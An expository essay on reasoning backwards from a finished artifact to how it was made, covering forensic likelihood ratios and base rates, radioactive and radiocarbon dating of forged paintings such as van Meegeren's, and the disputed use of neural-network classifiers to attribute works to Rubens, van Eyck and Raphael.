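# Inferring how an artifact was produced from the artifact alone

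## What a finished product can say about how it was made

Art historians, forensic scientists, literary scholars and computer scientists all try to infer how an artifact was produced from the artifact alone. They work backwards from the finished thing to its materials, its maker or the steps of its making, usually because records are missing or because somebody had a reason to falsify them. James G. Scott's *What Can a Finished Product Prove About How It Was Made?* works through a hypothetical lawsuit in which one drug company accuses another of using its protected manufacturing method, and the other denies it. Outsiders cannot see the production line, but anyone can buy the tablets. Suppose the two firms' tablets match in every test, with the same dissolution rate, hardness and impurities. That match is evidence of a copied process only if other processes would rarely have produced the same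 tablet.

If many ordinary choices of ingredients, drying conditions and compression force lead to the same tablet, the defendant has a good argument that, in Scott's words, "similar outputs do not identify a single process". To test this, Scott would have the plaintiff's experts make tablets with deliberately varied inputs, including the lawful alternatives, and see which combinations produce the disputed profile. Changing one input at a time may miss some of these combinations, because a drying condition can matter a good deal with one formulation and hardly at all with another.

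The tablet in this example is the *product*, the finished artifact under examination. The *process* is how it was made, including the materials, tools, maker and steps. A *trace* is any measurable feature of the product that depends on the process, such as hardness if it changes with compression force. An examiner can infer little from a trace without a *reference set*, a collection of products of known origin to compare with the questioned one. Scott's experiment in effect produces a reference set to order.

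A finished product usually has many features to measure. Max Houck (2010), in *An Investigation into the Foundational Principles of Forensic Science*, lists about two dozen ingredients and production settings for an ordinary aspirin tablet, from the lubricant to the type of punch, and a change in any of them may leave a discernible difference between batches. Houck adds that working backwards from such differences only sometimes succeeds. Even when part of a product's history is traceable in principle, an investigator may not be able to recover it in the detail needed.

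### Many processes, one product

If two processes yield exactly the same tablet, a better microscope will not show which one made it. A process is *identifiable* when no rival process would have yielded the same product, and production is many-to-one when several would. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, make the same point about the past in general. Even if the laws of nature were strictly deterministic, someone who knew them and the present perfectly could not recover the past if two different past states led to the same present one.

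A coarse measurement can make it seem that different processes yield the same product when they don't. Houck's example is cotton and rayon fibres, which are easy to tell apart under a polarized light microscope, though an infrared spectrometer identifies both as "cellulosic". An examiner using the spectrometer should try another instrument before concluding that the origin can't be recovered. The answer also depends on how specific the question is. Small batches of aspirin come from a single-punch machine and large ones from a rotary press, but both compress the same powder in much the same way, so a tablet might show clearly that a machine pressed it but not which kind.

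Questions about a product's origin fall into four kinds. The first concerns date and materials, such as whether a canvas is old enough to be a Vermeer or is one of Han van Meegeren's twentieth-century forgeries. The second is who made the product. The third is its source, such as the particular camera, factory or earlier version it came from. The fourth is the steps that produced it, such as how a language model got from a problem to its answer. A good answer to one kind of question can be useless for another. For example, if a tablet contains a colourant that first went on sale in a known year, the tablet can't have been made before then, but that wouldn't show who pressed it.

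### How much a trace should move an examiner

Most traces are less clear-cut than an exact match between two processes. One process makes the trace likely, a rival makes it less likely, and the examiner has to weigh the difference. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed trace under one process divided by its probability under the rival. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines this ratio with whatever the examiner had reason to believe beforehand:

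posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, for two processes H₁ and H₂ and a trace E,

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

If both processes would leave a trace equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and finding the trace doesn't change the odds. In many-to-one production, where different processes yield the same product, this is true of every trace.

Suppose a test catches 90% of the products with some suspected origin and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The 1% is its *false positive rate*, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. How often a flag is right also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the suspected origin is among the products tested. If the base rate is 1 in 20, the prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 19, so a flag is right about 83% of the time. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the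 prior odds are 1 to 999, the posterior odds are 90 to 999, and a flag is right about 8% of the time. In a batch of 100,000 products with that lower base rate, the test would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999.

The test is the same in both cases, but a test that performs well on suspicious items may do very badly when someone runs it on everything. The product can't be the only evidence, because the base rate has to come from knowledge of the market or of how the products under test came to the laboratory.

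Sober and Steel give a similar example of a system that is in state 0 or state 1. If it was in state 0 in the past, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96. If it was in state 1 then, it is in state 1 now with probability 0.98. Observing 0 today therefore favours a past 0 over a past 1 by 0.96/0.02, or 48 to 1. They follow the statistician Richard Royall in counting any ratio above 8 as strong evidence. Yet they point out that this evidence alone doesn't show that the past state was probably 0. If only one such system in 1,000 started in state 0, the probability that this one did is still below 5% after the observation.

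A second trace can make up for a low base rate. If another test with the same error rates also flags the product, and the two tests err independently, the ratios multiply to 8,100 and the 8% rises to about 89%. This result depends heavily on the tests being independent. Hardness and dissolution rate, for example, may both follow from compression force. If so, a tablet that matches on one will tend to match on the other however it was made, and multiplying the two ratios counts much of the same evidence twice.

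### Closed lists and open ones

The odds form compares two processes that the examiner has already thought of. This is reasonable for a *closed-set question*, where the examiner has a list of candidate processes and good reason to assume that one of them is correct. But it can mislead badly when applied to an *open-set question*, where the true process may not be on any list made beforehand.

Suppose three candidate processes would produce an observed trace with probabilities of 3%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the examiner considers them equally likely beforehand. If the real process must be one of the three, the first has a probability of about 96%. But even the first would produce this trace only 3% of the time, which should make the examiner doubt that the list is complete. If there is a 10% prior chance that the real process is an unlisted one that would produce the trace 60% of the time, the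 first candidate's probability drops to about 13%, and the unlisted process accounts for nearly all the rest. In practice nobody knows those last two inputs, so when the list may be incomplete, it is often more honest to report that a candidate fits better than its named rivals without giving a probability.

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland defines a "smoking gun" as a trace that picks out one hypothesis as the best explanation among those currently available. A later hypothesis may turn out to explain the trace better. Cleland gives the example of the Martian meteorite ALH84001, which contains tiny, very pure magnetite crystals of a shape that some bacteria on Earth make and that no known non-living process produces. One team called the crystals a smoking gun for Martian life. Most scientists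 held back, many because nobody had ruled out an undiscovered non-living process. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011), Cleland goes further and allows that the correct hypothesis about a past event may never occur to anyone.

Houck doubts claims of a unique source for a related reason. To prove that a fibre could have come from only one garment, an examiner would have to test every garment in existence. The examiner can only place the fibre in as small a class as the method allows.

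### Whether traces last

Cleland is optimistic about finding evidence in a product of how it was made, because events tend to leave redundant traces. When a baseball breaks a window, glass flies everywhere, and a few well-placed pieces are enough to infer the breakage. A criminal who wants to leave no evidence has to deal with footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and wiping away one of these does not remove the others. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination: an event typically leaves many separate sets of effects, any one of which is enough to infer it. Cleland concludes that it is hard to get away with planting a few false traces, because other traces will usually reveal the deception.

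Cleland's main scientific example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Sediments from that time contain unusually high amounts of iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust, so the plausible causes were an asteroid and volcanoes. Geologists then found quartz with a pattern of fractures that volcanoes do not produce, which favoured the asteroid. They also found glass droplets and thick deposits of soot, and Cleland argues that even without the iridium they would have had excellent grounds for inferring an impact.

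Sober and Steel start from the other end, with a single line of descent from past to present, and ask what happens to information on the way. They measure it by *mutual information*, which is how much, on average, observing one variable teaches about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when the two variables are independent and positive otherwise. Now let D be a distant cause, P a later state and E a present effect, and suppose D influences E only by way of P, so that someone who knows P would learn nothing more about E from D. The *data processing inequality* is then:

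if D → P → E, then I(D;E) ≤ I(P;E) and I(D;E) ≤ I(D;P)

The present effect carries no more information about a distant cause than the intermediate state did, and no more than it carries about the intermediate state itself. Each further step can preserve the remaining information or lose some of it, but can't restore what an earlier step lost.

A chain of copyists illustrates how quickly information about an original can be lost. The original is a single digit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each copyist works from the previous copy and gets the digit wrong one time in ten. The first copy carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original, the second 0.32, the third 0.20 and the tenth less than 0.01. A 0 in the first copy gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of an original 0. For a 0 in the second copy, the ratio is about 4.6, which is below Royall's threshold for strong evidence,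 and by the tenth it is about 1.2.

The inequality does not refute Cleland, because it holds within one chain and her broken window starts many chains. Sober and Steel acknowledge that branching creates new lines of descent, and that a hundred living descendants may together provide more information about a remote ancestor than about a recent one that few of them share. Two separate lines of copyists, each two copies long and each ending in 0, give a combined ratio of about 21, which is higher than the ratio from one first-hand copy.

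Cleland's view applies where a process left several traces by separate routes and the examiner can reach them. Many of the scattered effects that Cleland relies on, such as workshop waste, letters and witnesses, lie outside the product. When the product is the only evidence, all information about the process has to pass through it before it can be measured. The data processing inequality then applies, and no analysis can extract more information about the process than the product contains. Any remaining redundancy has to come from features of the product that the maker did not set all together. Anything that later happens to the product adds another step between the process and the measurement.

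How much an artifact reveals about its past also depends on the kind of process that produced it. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size in which every individual now has some trait. They compare the probability of this outcome if 80 out of 100 individuals once had the trait with its probability if 20 did. If the trait spread by pure chance, their formulas give a long-run ratio of 4 between the two probabilities, assuming no mutation. If natural selection favoured the trait, the ratio is lower, about 1.1 for a moderate advantage, because selection would have made the trait universal from almost any starting point. If selection opposed the trait, the ratio can run into the hundreds. Darwin similarly noticed that fins are poor evidence that whales and fish are close relatives, because swimming animals need fins anyway. By the same reasoning, a hardness that every tablet maker aims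 for should be weaker evidence of how a tablet was made than an impurity nobody wanted.

None of this settles how much information has survived in a given case. Derek Turner argued in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that Cleland's optimism does not follow from redundancy alone, and predicted that science would probably never know the colours of dinosaurs. Then palaeontologists found melanosomes, the microscopic bodies that hold pigment, in fossil feathers, and in 2010 they described one small dinosaur's tail stripes as chestnut to reddish-brown. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), Turner concedes that his prediction was wrong but still rejects optimism, arguing that whether information survives is an empirical question to be settled case by case. The episode is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the fossils had held the information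 all along and nobody had known how to read it.

Researchers disagree about how well a dinosaur's colour can be inferred from its fossilized melanosomes. Andrea Lius reports in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* that a 2019 study found predictions of feather colour from melanosome shape to be 62% accurate. The palaeontologist Maria McNamara compares that with the 95% confidence scientists usually ask for, and doubts that shape is a reliable guide to colour at all. The comparison is a little unfair, because accuracy and statistical confidence are different quantities, and 62% would be respectable if the method were choosing among many colours. Jakob Vinther, who developed the method, replies that it works well for black and reddish-brown. It has trouble telling grey from some shades of blue, because in living birds both colours come from wide, long melanosomes.

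## Dating a painting by the lead in its white paint

Unlike fossils, paintings are often made to mislead people about their age, because a modern picture that passes for a seventeenth-century one can sell for a lot of money.

Han van Meegeren was a Dutch painter whom critics had come to consider third-rate. Grøn recounts in *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text on the case, how a dealer brought a religious picture with Vermeer's signature to Abraham Bredius, the leading Vermeer expert of the time, in August 1937. Bredius studied it for a few days, certified it and announced the discovery in print. By the end of the year the Rembrandt Society had bought the picture, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, for 520,000 guilders. More unknown Vermeers followed, and one went to Hermann Göring. After the war investigators traced that sale to van Meegeren, and the Dutch authorities arrested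 him in May 1945. In July he said that he had painted Göring's Vermeer, along with *Disciples at Emmaus*, four other Vermeers and two pictures sold as Pieter de Hooch's.

Van Meegeren had a reason to lie, since he faced a charge of treason for selling a national treasure to the enemy. *Counting Vermeer*, a study from the RKD, the Dutch institute for art history, describes how the court appointed an international committee, led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, to examine the pictures. The committee could look for anachronisms, meaning materials that did not exist at a painting's supposed date. Such a material gives a painting an earliest possible date, or *terminus post quem*.

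Van Meegeren had tried hard to avoid leaving evidence of forgery. *The Mysterious Box* (Keisch, 1970), a booklet for young readers, explains that he scraped the paint off cheap old pictures to reuse their canvases and tried to use Vermeer's pigments. Old oil paint is very hard, so he mixed in a chemical that set into Bakelite, an early plastic, when he baked the finished picture. The experts found the Bakelite and, in some pictures, cobalt blue, which was not made for artists until long after Vermeer's death. According to the art magazine *Studio International* (1967), van Meegeren had paid a large sum for a few ounces of natural ultramarine and then adulterated it with the cobalt.

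Even so, some experts continued to believe *Disciples at Emmaus* was genuine. An anachronism is very good evidence of forgery, but a more careful forger might not leave one. The doubters needed a test that did not depend on van Meegeren's mistakes.

### Lead-210 and radium

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) proposed a method for dating paintings in *Dating and Authenticating Works of Art by Measurement of Natural Alpha Emitters*. It uses white lead, a pigment that artists have used for many centuries. The lead comes from ore that also contains a little uranium, which decays through a long series of radioactive elements into stable lead. The method relies on two members of this series, radium-226, which has a half-life of about 1,600 years, and lead-210, which forms later in the series and has a half-life of 22 years. In undisturbed ore, each forms as fast as it decays, so radium-226 and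 lead-210 have the same activity, meaning the same number of disintegrations per minute.

Smelting upsets this balance. Lead-210 behaves chemically like any other lead and stays with the metal, while most of the radium goes into the slag. Keisch puts the usual loss of radium at 90 or 95%. With most of its supply gone, the lead-210 dwindles until its activity matches that of the little radium that remains:

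[Pb]t − [Ra] = ([Pb]0 − [Ra]) e^(−kt)

[Pb]t and [Ra] are the activities of lead-210 and radium-226 today, per gram of lead, [Pb]0 is the activity of lead-210 at the time of smelting, and t is the number of years since then. The decay constant of lead-210, k, is ln 2 / 22, or about 0.0315 per year. The equation treats the radium as constant, which is a small simplification because radium would lose only about 7% of its activity in 150 years.

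To measure the lead-210 and radium in the paint, a chemist dissolves a sample in acid and stirs the solution with a silver disc. Polonium-210, a short-lived descendant of lead-210, settles on the disc, and a detector counts the alpha particles it gives off. The chemist uses this count as a proxy for the activity of lead-210, then extracts the radium from the remaining solution and counts that too. About 20 milligrams of paint is enough. A group tried something similar around 1940, but the results were useless because it could measure only the total alpha radiation, which mixes radium with its descendants.

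Keisch and colleagues tested the method on white lead of known date. In all 35 samples from the twentieth century, lead-210 was more active than radium. In the ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, the two activities were equal within measurement error. A test that failed one time in five could plausibly succeed on all ten of these older samples. But the physics predicts the result, and Keisch later reported that the pattern had held in hundreds of samples.

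### Two imaginary paintings

The 1967 paper works through two hypothetical pictures, both supposedly from the seventeenth century, which a forger might instead have painted in 1922. White lead from painting A has an activity of 2.0 for lead-210 and 0.1 for radium. If the painting were 350 years old, the lead-210 would have started at

[Pb]0 = 0.1 + (2.0 − 0.1) × e^(0.0315 × 350) ≈ 120,000

The highest starting values in samples of known date were 100 to 200, so the painting cannot date from the seventeenth century. If it dated from 1922, two half-lives before the measurement, the lead-210 would have started at 7.7, an ordinary value.

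Painting B measures 1.5 for lead-210 and 1.4 for radium, a difference smaller than the measurement error. If the paint had been made in 1922, its lead-210 would have started at about 1.8, only 1.3 times the radium. Keisch and colleagues call this starting ratio the separation factor, and in known samples it ranged from about 6 to more than 1,000. Even if the true difference between the two measurements were 0.6, hidden by error, the factor would be less than 3. So if the paint were modern, smelting would have removed less than two-thirds of the radium, whereas a factor of 6, the lowest in the known samples, means a loss of more than 80%.

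Solving the equation for t doesn't work, because nobody knows the starting lead-210 value for a particular painting. If painting A started at 2.0, like one English white lead made in 1965, its paint would be brand new. With a starting value of 16, the most common one, it would be about 67 years old, and with 200 it would be nearly 150. Keisch and colleagues therefore give up on exact ages. The uncertainty hardly affects the choice between the seventeenth century and the twentieth, though, because going back 350 years multiplies the excess of lead-210 over radium by about 60,000, far more than any known variation in ore or smelting.

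The near-certainty assumes that the picture comes from one of those two centuries, which makes this a closed-set question. If it could also be from the nineteenth century, a result like B's is much less decisive. By the paper's statistics, the odds are better than 100 to 1 against B having been painted after 1900, but only about 3 to 1 against a date later than the early nineteenth century. The authors say they did not see lead-210 and radium in balance in any of their eleven nineteenth-century samples, but the error margins on two of them are wide enough to allow it. Once the balance has returned, the test cannot distinguish a 1780 painting from a 1650 one.

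### The verdict on van Meegeren

The two-century premise was reasonable for the disputed Vermeers, because either Vermeer had painted them or van Meegeren had, as he said, between 1936 and 1942. In 1968, a year after the first paper, Keisch published the booklet *Dating works of art through their natural radioactivity*. *Art Forgery*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln mathematics exercise based on the case, credits him with settling the status of *Disciples at Emmaus* that year. Keisch's booklet says that the paint in every suspected van Meegeren tested, including the best of them, could not have been more than 30 or 40 years old. That limit seems tighter than the 1967 reasoning justifies, given how much starting values vary, but a limit of 150 years would also have excluded Vermeer.

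The measurement did not show that van Meegeren was the painter. Keisch concludes only that he was "probably" telling the truth. The case for his authorship depends on other evidence, such as his confession and the new "Vermeer" he painted in custody to prove he could.

Other materials in a sample can distort the test. Gypsum, a common ingredient of the ground beneath the paint, interferes with the radium measurement. When Keisch and colleagues mixed 10% gypsum into white lead, the apparent radium fell to about a quarter of its true value, which could make a genuine old master look modern. Some natural mineral pigments are radioactive enough to hide the imbalance in a modern paint. The researchers therefore sample nearly pure white lead, but even that may contain too little radioactivity to measure. One recent lead compound they tested had so little radioactivity that it could have passed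 for old.

A forger could also, in principle, pass the test by making white lead from old metal, because the equation gives the time since the metal was smelted. A length of sixteenth-century English lead pipe in the 1967 study, for example, showed no measurable excess of lead-210.

The method also works on any given forgery for only a limited time. A picture painted with fresh white lead in 1937 still had about 39% of its excess lead-210 in 1967 but has about 6% in 2026, so forgeries from van Meegeren's time are becoming hard to tell from old paintings this way.

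### Carbon from nuclear tests

Carbon dating is a better test for forgeries made after about 1950. Plants absorb a little radioactive carbon-14 from the air as they grow. After harvest they absorb no more, and the carbon-14 they contain decays over thousands of years. In a painting on linen, both the canvas and the oil that binds the pigment come from plants, so both can be dated this way.

Nuclear explosions release neutrons, some of which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. By the time of the 1963 test ban, the amount in the atmosphere had nearly doubled, according to The New York Times' *How Nuclear Bomb Tests Are Helping to Identify Art Forgeries*. It then fell as the oceans and living things took up the excess. This rise and fall is called the *bomb peak*. Oil from seeds harvested during the peak contains more carbon-14 than any earlier oil. The idea of using this to detect forgeries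 goes back to the 1970s, but the measurement then required several hundred milligrams of material (Hendriks, 2021), which is a lot to cut out of a painting.

Hendriks and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating*, reduced the paint sample to less than 200 micrograms, about a hundredth of what the lead test needs. They tested a folk-art picture signed "Sarah Honn" and dated 5 May 1866. The American forger Robert Trotter painted it in 1985, as he admitted at his trial. The team took one fibre from the canvas and one chip of paint from a spot with only inorganic pigments, so that the paint's carbon would come from the oil.

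The oil contained too much carbon-14 to date from before the bomb tests, which rules out 1866. *Exposing modern forgers* (2019), a press release from ETH Zurich, where the team worked, gives two possible harvest periods for the seeds, 1958–1961 and 1983–1989, because atmospheric carbon-14 passed through the same level once while rising and again while falling. The measurement can't distinguish between the two periods, but Trotter's confession fits the later one.

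The canvas, by contrast, was consistent with the nineteenth century, but this is very weak evidence for the signature. Physics Today's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* (2019) dates the canvas only to between the late 1600s and the mid-1900s, because variations in carbon-14 levels before 1950 make precise dating difficult. Laboratories have usually dated only the support, such as the canvas, and if this team had done the same, the picture would have passed the test.

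The team could infer from the mismatch between the two dates that Trotter had put new paint on an old canvas, as van Meegeren had done half a century earlier. Old canvases are easy enough to find, but a forger who grinds up old paint still has to bind it with oil, and fresh oil reveals the forgery's date. The check would miss forgeries made with oil stored since before the tests, and any made before 1950, including all of van Meegeren's.

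The study demonstrated the method on a single picture whose history the researchers already knew, so it provides no error rate. The dates also refer to the harvest, not to the painting. In her doctoral thesis, *The Art of Microscale Radiocarbon (14C) Dating of Paintings*, Hendriks (2019) tested an authentic picture that Franz Rederer signed in 1963 and found that the oil was four or five years older than the signature. Such a lag doesn't matter when the claimed date is 1866, but it would in a dispute over whether an artist painted something in 1960 or 1964.

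Later treatment of a painting can cause larger errors. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment* warns that little of the original binder may survive in an old picture, and that synthetic resins from varnishing, retouching or restoration can contaminate what is left. Resins made from petroleum contain no carbon-14 and make a sample seem older. Fresh plant oil added by a restorer would make it seem younger, and could cast suspicion on a genuine old picture. The Rederer picture was an easy case because it had no varnish and no history of restoration.

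### More from the same white paint

White lead is a carbonate, so the pigment itself contains carbon. Traditional makers stacked lead with vinegar and manure, and the fermenting manure gave off carbon dioxide with about as much carbon-14 as the air of the time. Industrial makers used carbon dioxide depleted in carbon-14. Hendriks found that this difference survives in the paint, so measuring the pigment's carbon-14 can show how it was made and roughly when. One sample can now yield separate dates for the pigment and the oil, which should make it harder to forge an old painting by mixing old pigment with new oil. Chalk, a common filler, complicates the analysis because it is also a carbonate.

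The stable isotopes of lead can separate dates within the seventeenth century, which lead-210 cannot. Their proportions differ between ore deposits and do not change in smelting. *Time-dependent variation of lead isotopes of lead white in 17th century Dutch paintings* (D'Imporzano, Keune and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements from 77 well-dated works by 27 artists, with the isotope ratios combined into a single index. The index was fairly steady until 1642, shifted over the next five years and then settled at a slightly higher level. The shift coincides with the English Civil War, and England was the main source of Dutch lead.

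The index values of the two periods overlap somewhat. In the published figures, 14 of the 23 paintings from before 1642 have an index of 18.29 or less, compared with 2 of the 36 from 1648 to 1680. An index that low is therefore about 11 times as likely in a painting from the earlier period, though this ratio is probably a little too high because the cut-off comes from the same paintings. Vermeer was born in 1632 and was ten when the shift began, so a low value in a supposed Vermeer would be a reason for suspicion. It would not be proof, because the two later paintings with low values are from Dutch museums and the researchers accepted them as authentic.

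D'Imporzano and colleagues found no systematic difference between artists in the lead of their white paint. This would be expected if Dutch painters bought their white from makers who all used the same English lead.

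## Attributing a painting to a hand by its brushwork

Testing a painting's materials is little help in distinguishing between artists who worked in the same studio. Rubens had his assistants copy his compositions, and he charged twice as much for paintings by his own hand as for the workshop's, according to CODART, a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art. If a master and his assistants took their panels from the same batch and their paint from the same pot, tests of the lead and the oil will give the same date for their paintings, so an examiner has to study how they painted to tell them apart.

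The best-known method for attributing a painting to a particular painter comes from Giovanni Morelli, an Italian politician with medical training who began publishing on attribution in 1874. Experts at the time went mostly by a picture's general impression, but Morelli looked at earlobes, fingernails, toes and noses, which he thought each painter drew in much the same way throughout a career. *Leonardo, Morelli, and the Computational Mirror* (Langmead, Nygren and colleagues, 2021) describes how he pointed out the round ear and overdeveloped ball of the thumb in a portrait that Titian had signed and dated in 1552. These features could then help identify other paintings by Titian.

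The historian Carlo Ginzburg explained the reasoning in a 1979 essay on clues, comparing Morelli with Sigmund Freud and Sherlock Holmes. Morelli, Freud and Holmes's creator, Arthur Conan Doyle, had all studied medicine, and doctors infer a hidden disease from small signs that the patient doesn't control. A painter concentrates on a saint's expression but paints the earlobe out of habit, and a pupil copying the picture concentrates on the expression too. The likelihood ratio for the expression is therefore close to 1, while the earlobe may be strong evidence for one painter, much as an unwanted impurity is better evidence of a tablet's origin than its intended hardness.

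Morelli published drawings of ears and hands but no error rates. Langmead and colleagues automated part of his method, but not to test its accuracy. Their software found 3,205 faces in 1,866 images from the Kress Collection, extracted the eyes and mouths, and grouped them by the direction and strength of their edges. The groups did not come close to matching the artists. This is weak evidence against Morelli's method, because the software reduced each feature to ten numbers and used eyes and mouths, which were easier to find than hands but which painters attend to closely.

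### How a classifier scores a painting

Newer methods leave the choice of details to a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. Art Recognition, the Zurich company behind most of the recent disputes, has built models for more than 200 artists. Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* describes its procedure. The company collects photographs of accepted works by the artist and a contrast set of forgeries, copies, pupils' work and AI-generated imitations. It balances the subjects in the two sets so that the network can't succeed by learning, for instance, that one painter made more portraits. It also cuts the photographs into square patches, some close enough to show brushstrokes and others wide enough to show composition. Training adjusts the network until it gives high scores to the artist's work and low scores to the rest. The company can then run it on a disputed picture.

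Scores can vary a lot within one painting. In 2025 the company examined a version of Rubens's *Bath of Diana* that scholars had long considered a copy. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens’s most famous*, reports that ten of its 29 patches scored over 80% for Rubens, eight between 60% and 80%, seven between 50% and 60%, and four below 50%. The company treated scores of 50–60% as inconclusive but anything below 50% as clearly not authentic. This seems lopsided, since a score of 49% is about as inconclusive as one of 51%. The company concluded that Rubens had painted part of the picture, though not the figure of Diana. Nils Büttner, who chairs the Centrum Rubenianum, the leading authority on Rubens attributions, replied that a condition report made it clear the picture was not an original.

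A large number of patches can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human-Robot Collaborative Paintings* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified 88.8% of patches in a test on 15 paintings whose makers were known. A majority vote across each whole painting was right for 13 of the 15, or 86.7%. If errors on different patches were independent, a vote among just eleven patches would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Fifteen paintings is a small sample, but the result suggests that when a model misclassifies one patch, it tends to misclassify the neighbouring ones too.

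### Two versions of Saint Francis

In February 2026 Art Recognition announced results for two paintings of *Saint Francis of Assisi Receiving the Stigmata*, from about 1428–1432, which scholars have traditionally attributed to Jan van Eyck. One is in Philadelphia and the other in Turin. According to the Philadelphia museum's study *Jan van Eyck*, they are nearly identical in composition, but the Turin painting is four times larger. The result from Art Recognition's model was 91% negative for van Eyck for the Philadelphia painting and 86% negative for the Turin painting.

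A score of "91% negative" for van Eyck measures how strongly the network associates a photograph with one of its two categories. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you* explains why this shouldn't be read as a 91% probability that van Eyck did not paint the picture: neural networks are often overconfident. A model is *calibrated* if 91% of the pictures it rates 91% negative are by someone else. Checking this requires pictures whose makers are known, and the result holds only for a similar mix of pictures.

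If we generously assume that the van Eyck model is calibrated on a collection in which half the pictures are his, the Philadelphia picture's score of 91% negative gives a likelihood ratio of 0.91/0.09, or about 10, against van Eyck. Someone who had been 90% sure that he painted it should now be about 47% sure. For the Turin picture the ratio is about 6, less than the 8 that Royall requires for strong evidence, and the same person should still be 59% sure of the attribution. Multiplying the two ratios would be a mistake, because one model produced both scores from nearly the same composition.

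The same arithmetic limits what a positive result can show. Holland notes that the company's customers often include owners hoping to sell little-studied paintings they inherited. If one in 50 such paintings were genuine, a painting that scored 86% positive would still have only about an 11% chance of being genuine.

Maximiliaan Martens, a van Eyck specialist at Ghent University, doubts that the model could have learned van Eyck's brushwork. He told Artnet News, in *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm*, that the brushstrokes are "barely visible" even at a microscopic level. Counts of van Eyck's surviving works range from under 20 to about 25, and Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck's authorship* reports that Martens considers this too few to learn from, even if the model uses every square centimetre. He also asked whether the company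 had allowed for the pictures' condition, since both have been restored and the Philadelphia one is on parchment, an unusual surface for van Eyck.

Carina Popovici, the company's chief executive, has answered critics in more general terms. In MAD's *Art Recognition* (2025) she says that artists often keep signature patterns throughout their work despite visible changes of style, which is close to Morelli's assumption. She told Holland that the training sets are "the product of scholarly expertise". A model that also uses colour and composition could perhaps work without visible brushstrokes, but an assistant would have copied van Eyck's colour and composition, so they would not help much to separate the two. The small number of pictures is a harder objection to answer. In 2023 Popovici told Artnet News that it was "not possible to train A.I." on Vermeer's 30 paintings.

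A negative score wouldn't show who painted the pictures. Martens says in Infobae's *Polémica en torno a dos obras Jan van Eyck* (2026) that historians have no consensus on either version, and that van Eyck's use of a workshop makes his direct participation hard to establish. Till-Holger Borchert, another van Eyck expert, considers the results consistent with an existing view that both came from the workshop, according to Gallerix. If so, the model's negative result may be correct but matter less than it seems, because van Eyck could still have designed the composition or supervised the work.

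### Opposite answers about Raphael

Two AI models have also given opposite results for the same picture. The *de Brécy Tondo* is a round painting whose Madonna resembles the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford used a network trained on millions of faces to compare the two Madonnas. The similarity was high, and in 2023 he concluded that the paintings were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Art Recognition's model, whose analysis includes brushwork, gave an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted the tondo.

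Both measurements could be correct. Face-recognition networks can match a face despite changes in angle and lighting, so they should also match a face that a copyist has reproduced well. An original and a good copy would both score highly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the match is very weak evidence of who painted the picture.

The Bradford group then built a second model that did use brushwork, and Ugail said it too favoured Raphael. Art Recognition's *Raphael* attributes the remaining disagreement largely to the training images. Bradford used 49, and its contrast set contained no imitations of Madonna paintings, whereas Art Recognition used more than 100 and included fake Madonnas. The company published its dataset, so others can check this account. Busiakiewicz (2026), in *AI Raphael on the block*, reports that the London auction house Roseberys offered the tondo in February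 2026 as "After Raphael", with an estimate of £8,000–£12,000. The auctioneers evidently weren't persuaded by Bradford's attribution, though their opinion isn't an independent test either.

Bradford's second model was 98% accurate in validation, according to Navigating.art, but it only had to distinguish Raphael from a selection of other named painters. Accuracy falls when the alternatives are more alike. *Attribution and Evaluation of Works of Art* (Colizzi, Soares da Costa Filho and Lorusso, 2026) compared several models on 1,578 images relating to 16 painters of Rembrandt's school. The best model was right about 72% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing, though the right answer was always on the list. For *The Auctioneer*, a disputed portrait, it pointed to the circle of Rembrandt's pupil Aert de Gelder, but the researchers treated the result as inconclusive.

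*Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures on a dataset that also concentrates on comparable artists, such as a master's pupils and teachers. Recall, the share of an artist's works that a model attributes to that artist, reached 97.9%. A model with high recall can still accept many pupils' works as the master's, so calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the false positive rate. Accuracy was 95.8% on pictures the model classified with high confidence, which may well exclude disputed ones.

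### Several hands in one painting

Several people may have painted a workshop picture, and there may be no securely identified work by each assistant to train a model on. In *PATCH*, Van Horn, Smith and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such works by comparing parts of a painting with each other. They scan the height of the paint surface, cut the scan into one-centimetre squares and train a network to tell the squares of one region from those of another. If the network does no better than chance, the same person probably painted both regions under the same conditions. If it does better, the painter or the materials probably differ.

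The researchers tested this method on 25 small paintings of lilies by nine student artists, who all had the same kinds of brushes and paint. In 23 of the 300 possible pairs, both paintings were by the same student. The method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false ones, was 0.89 for same-artist pairs and 0.99 for different-artist pairs. When they used the matches to group the paintings, the groups corresponded correctly to the nine students.

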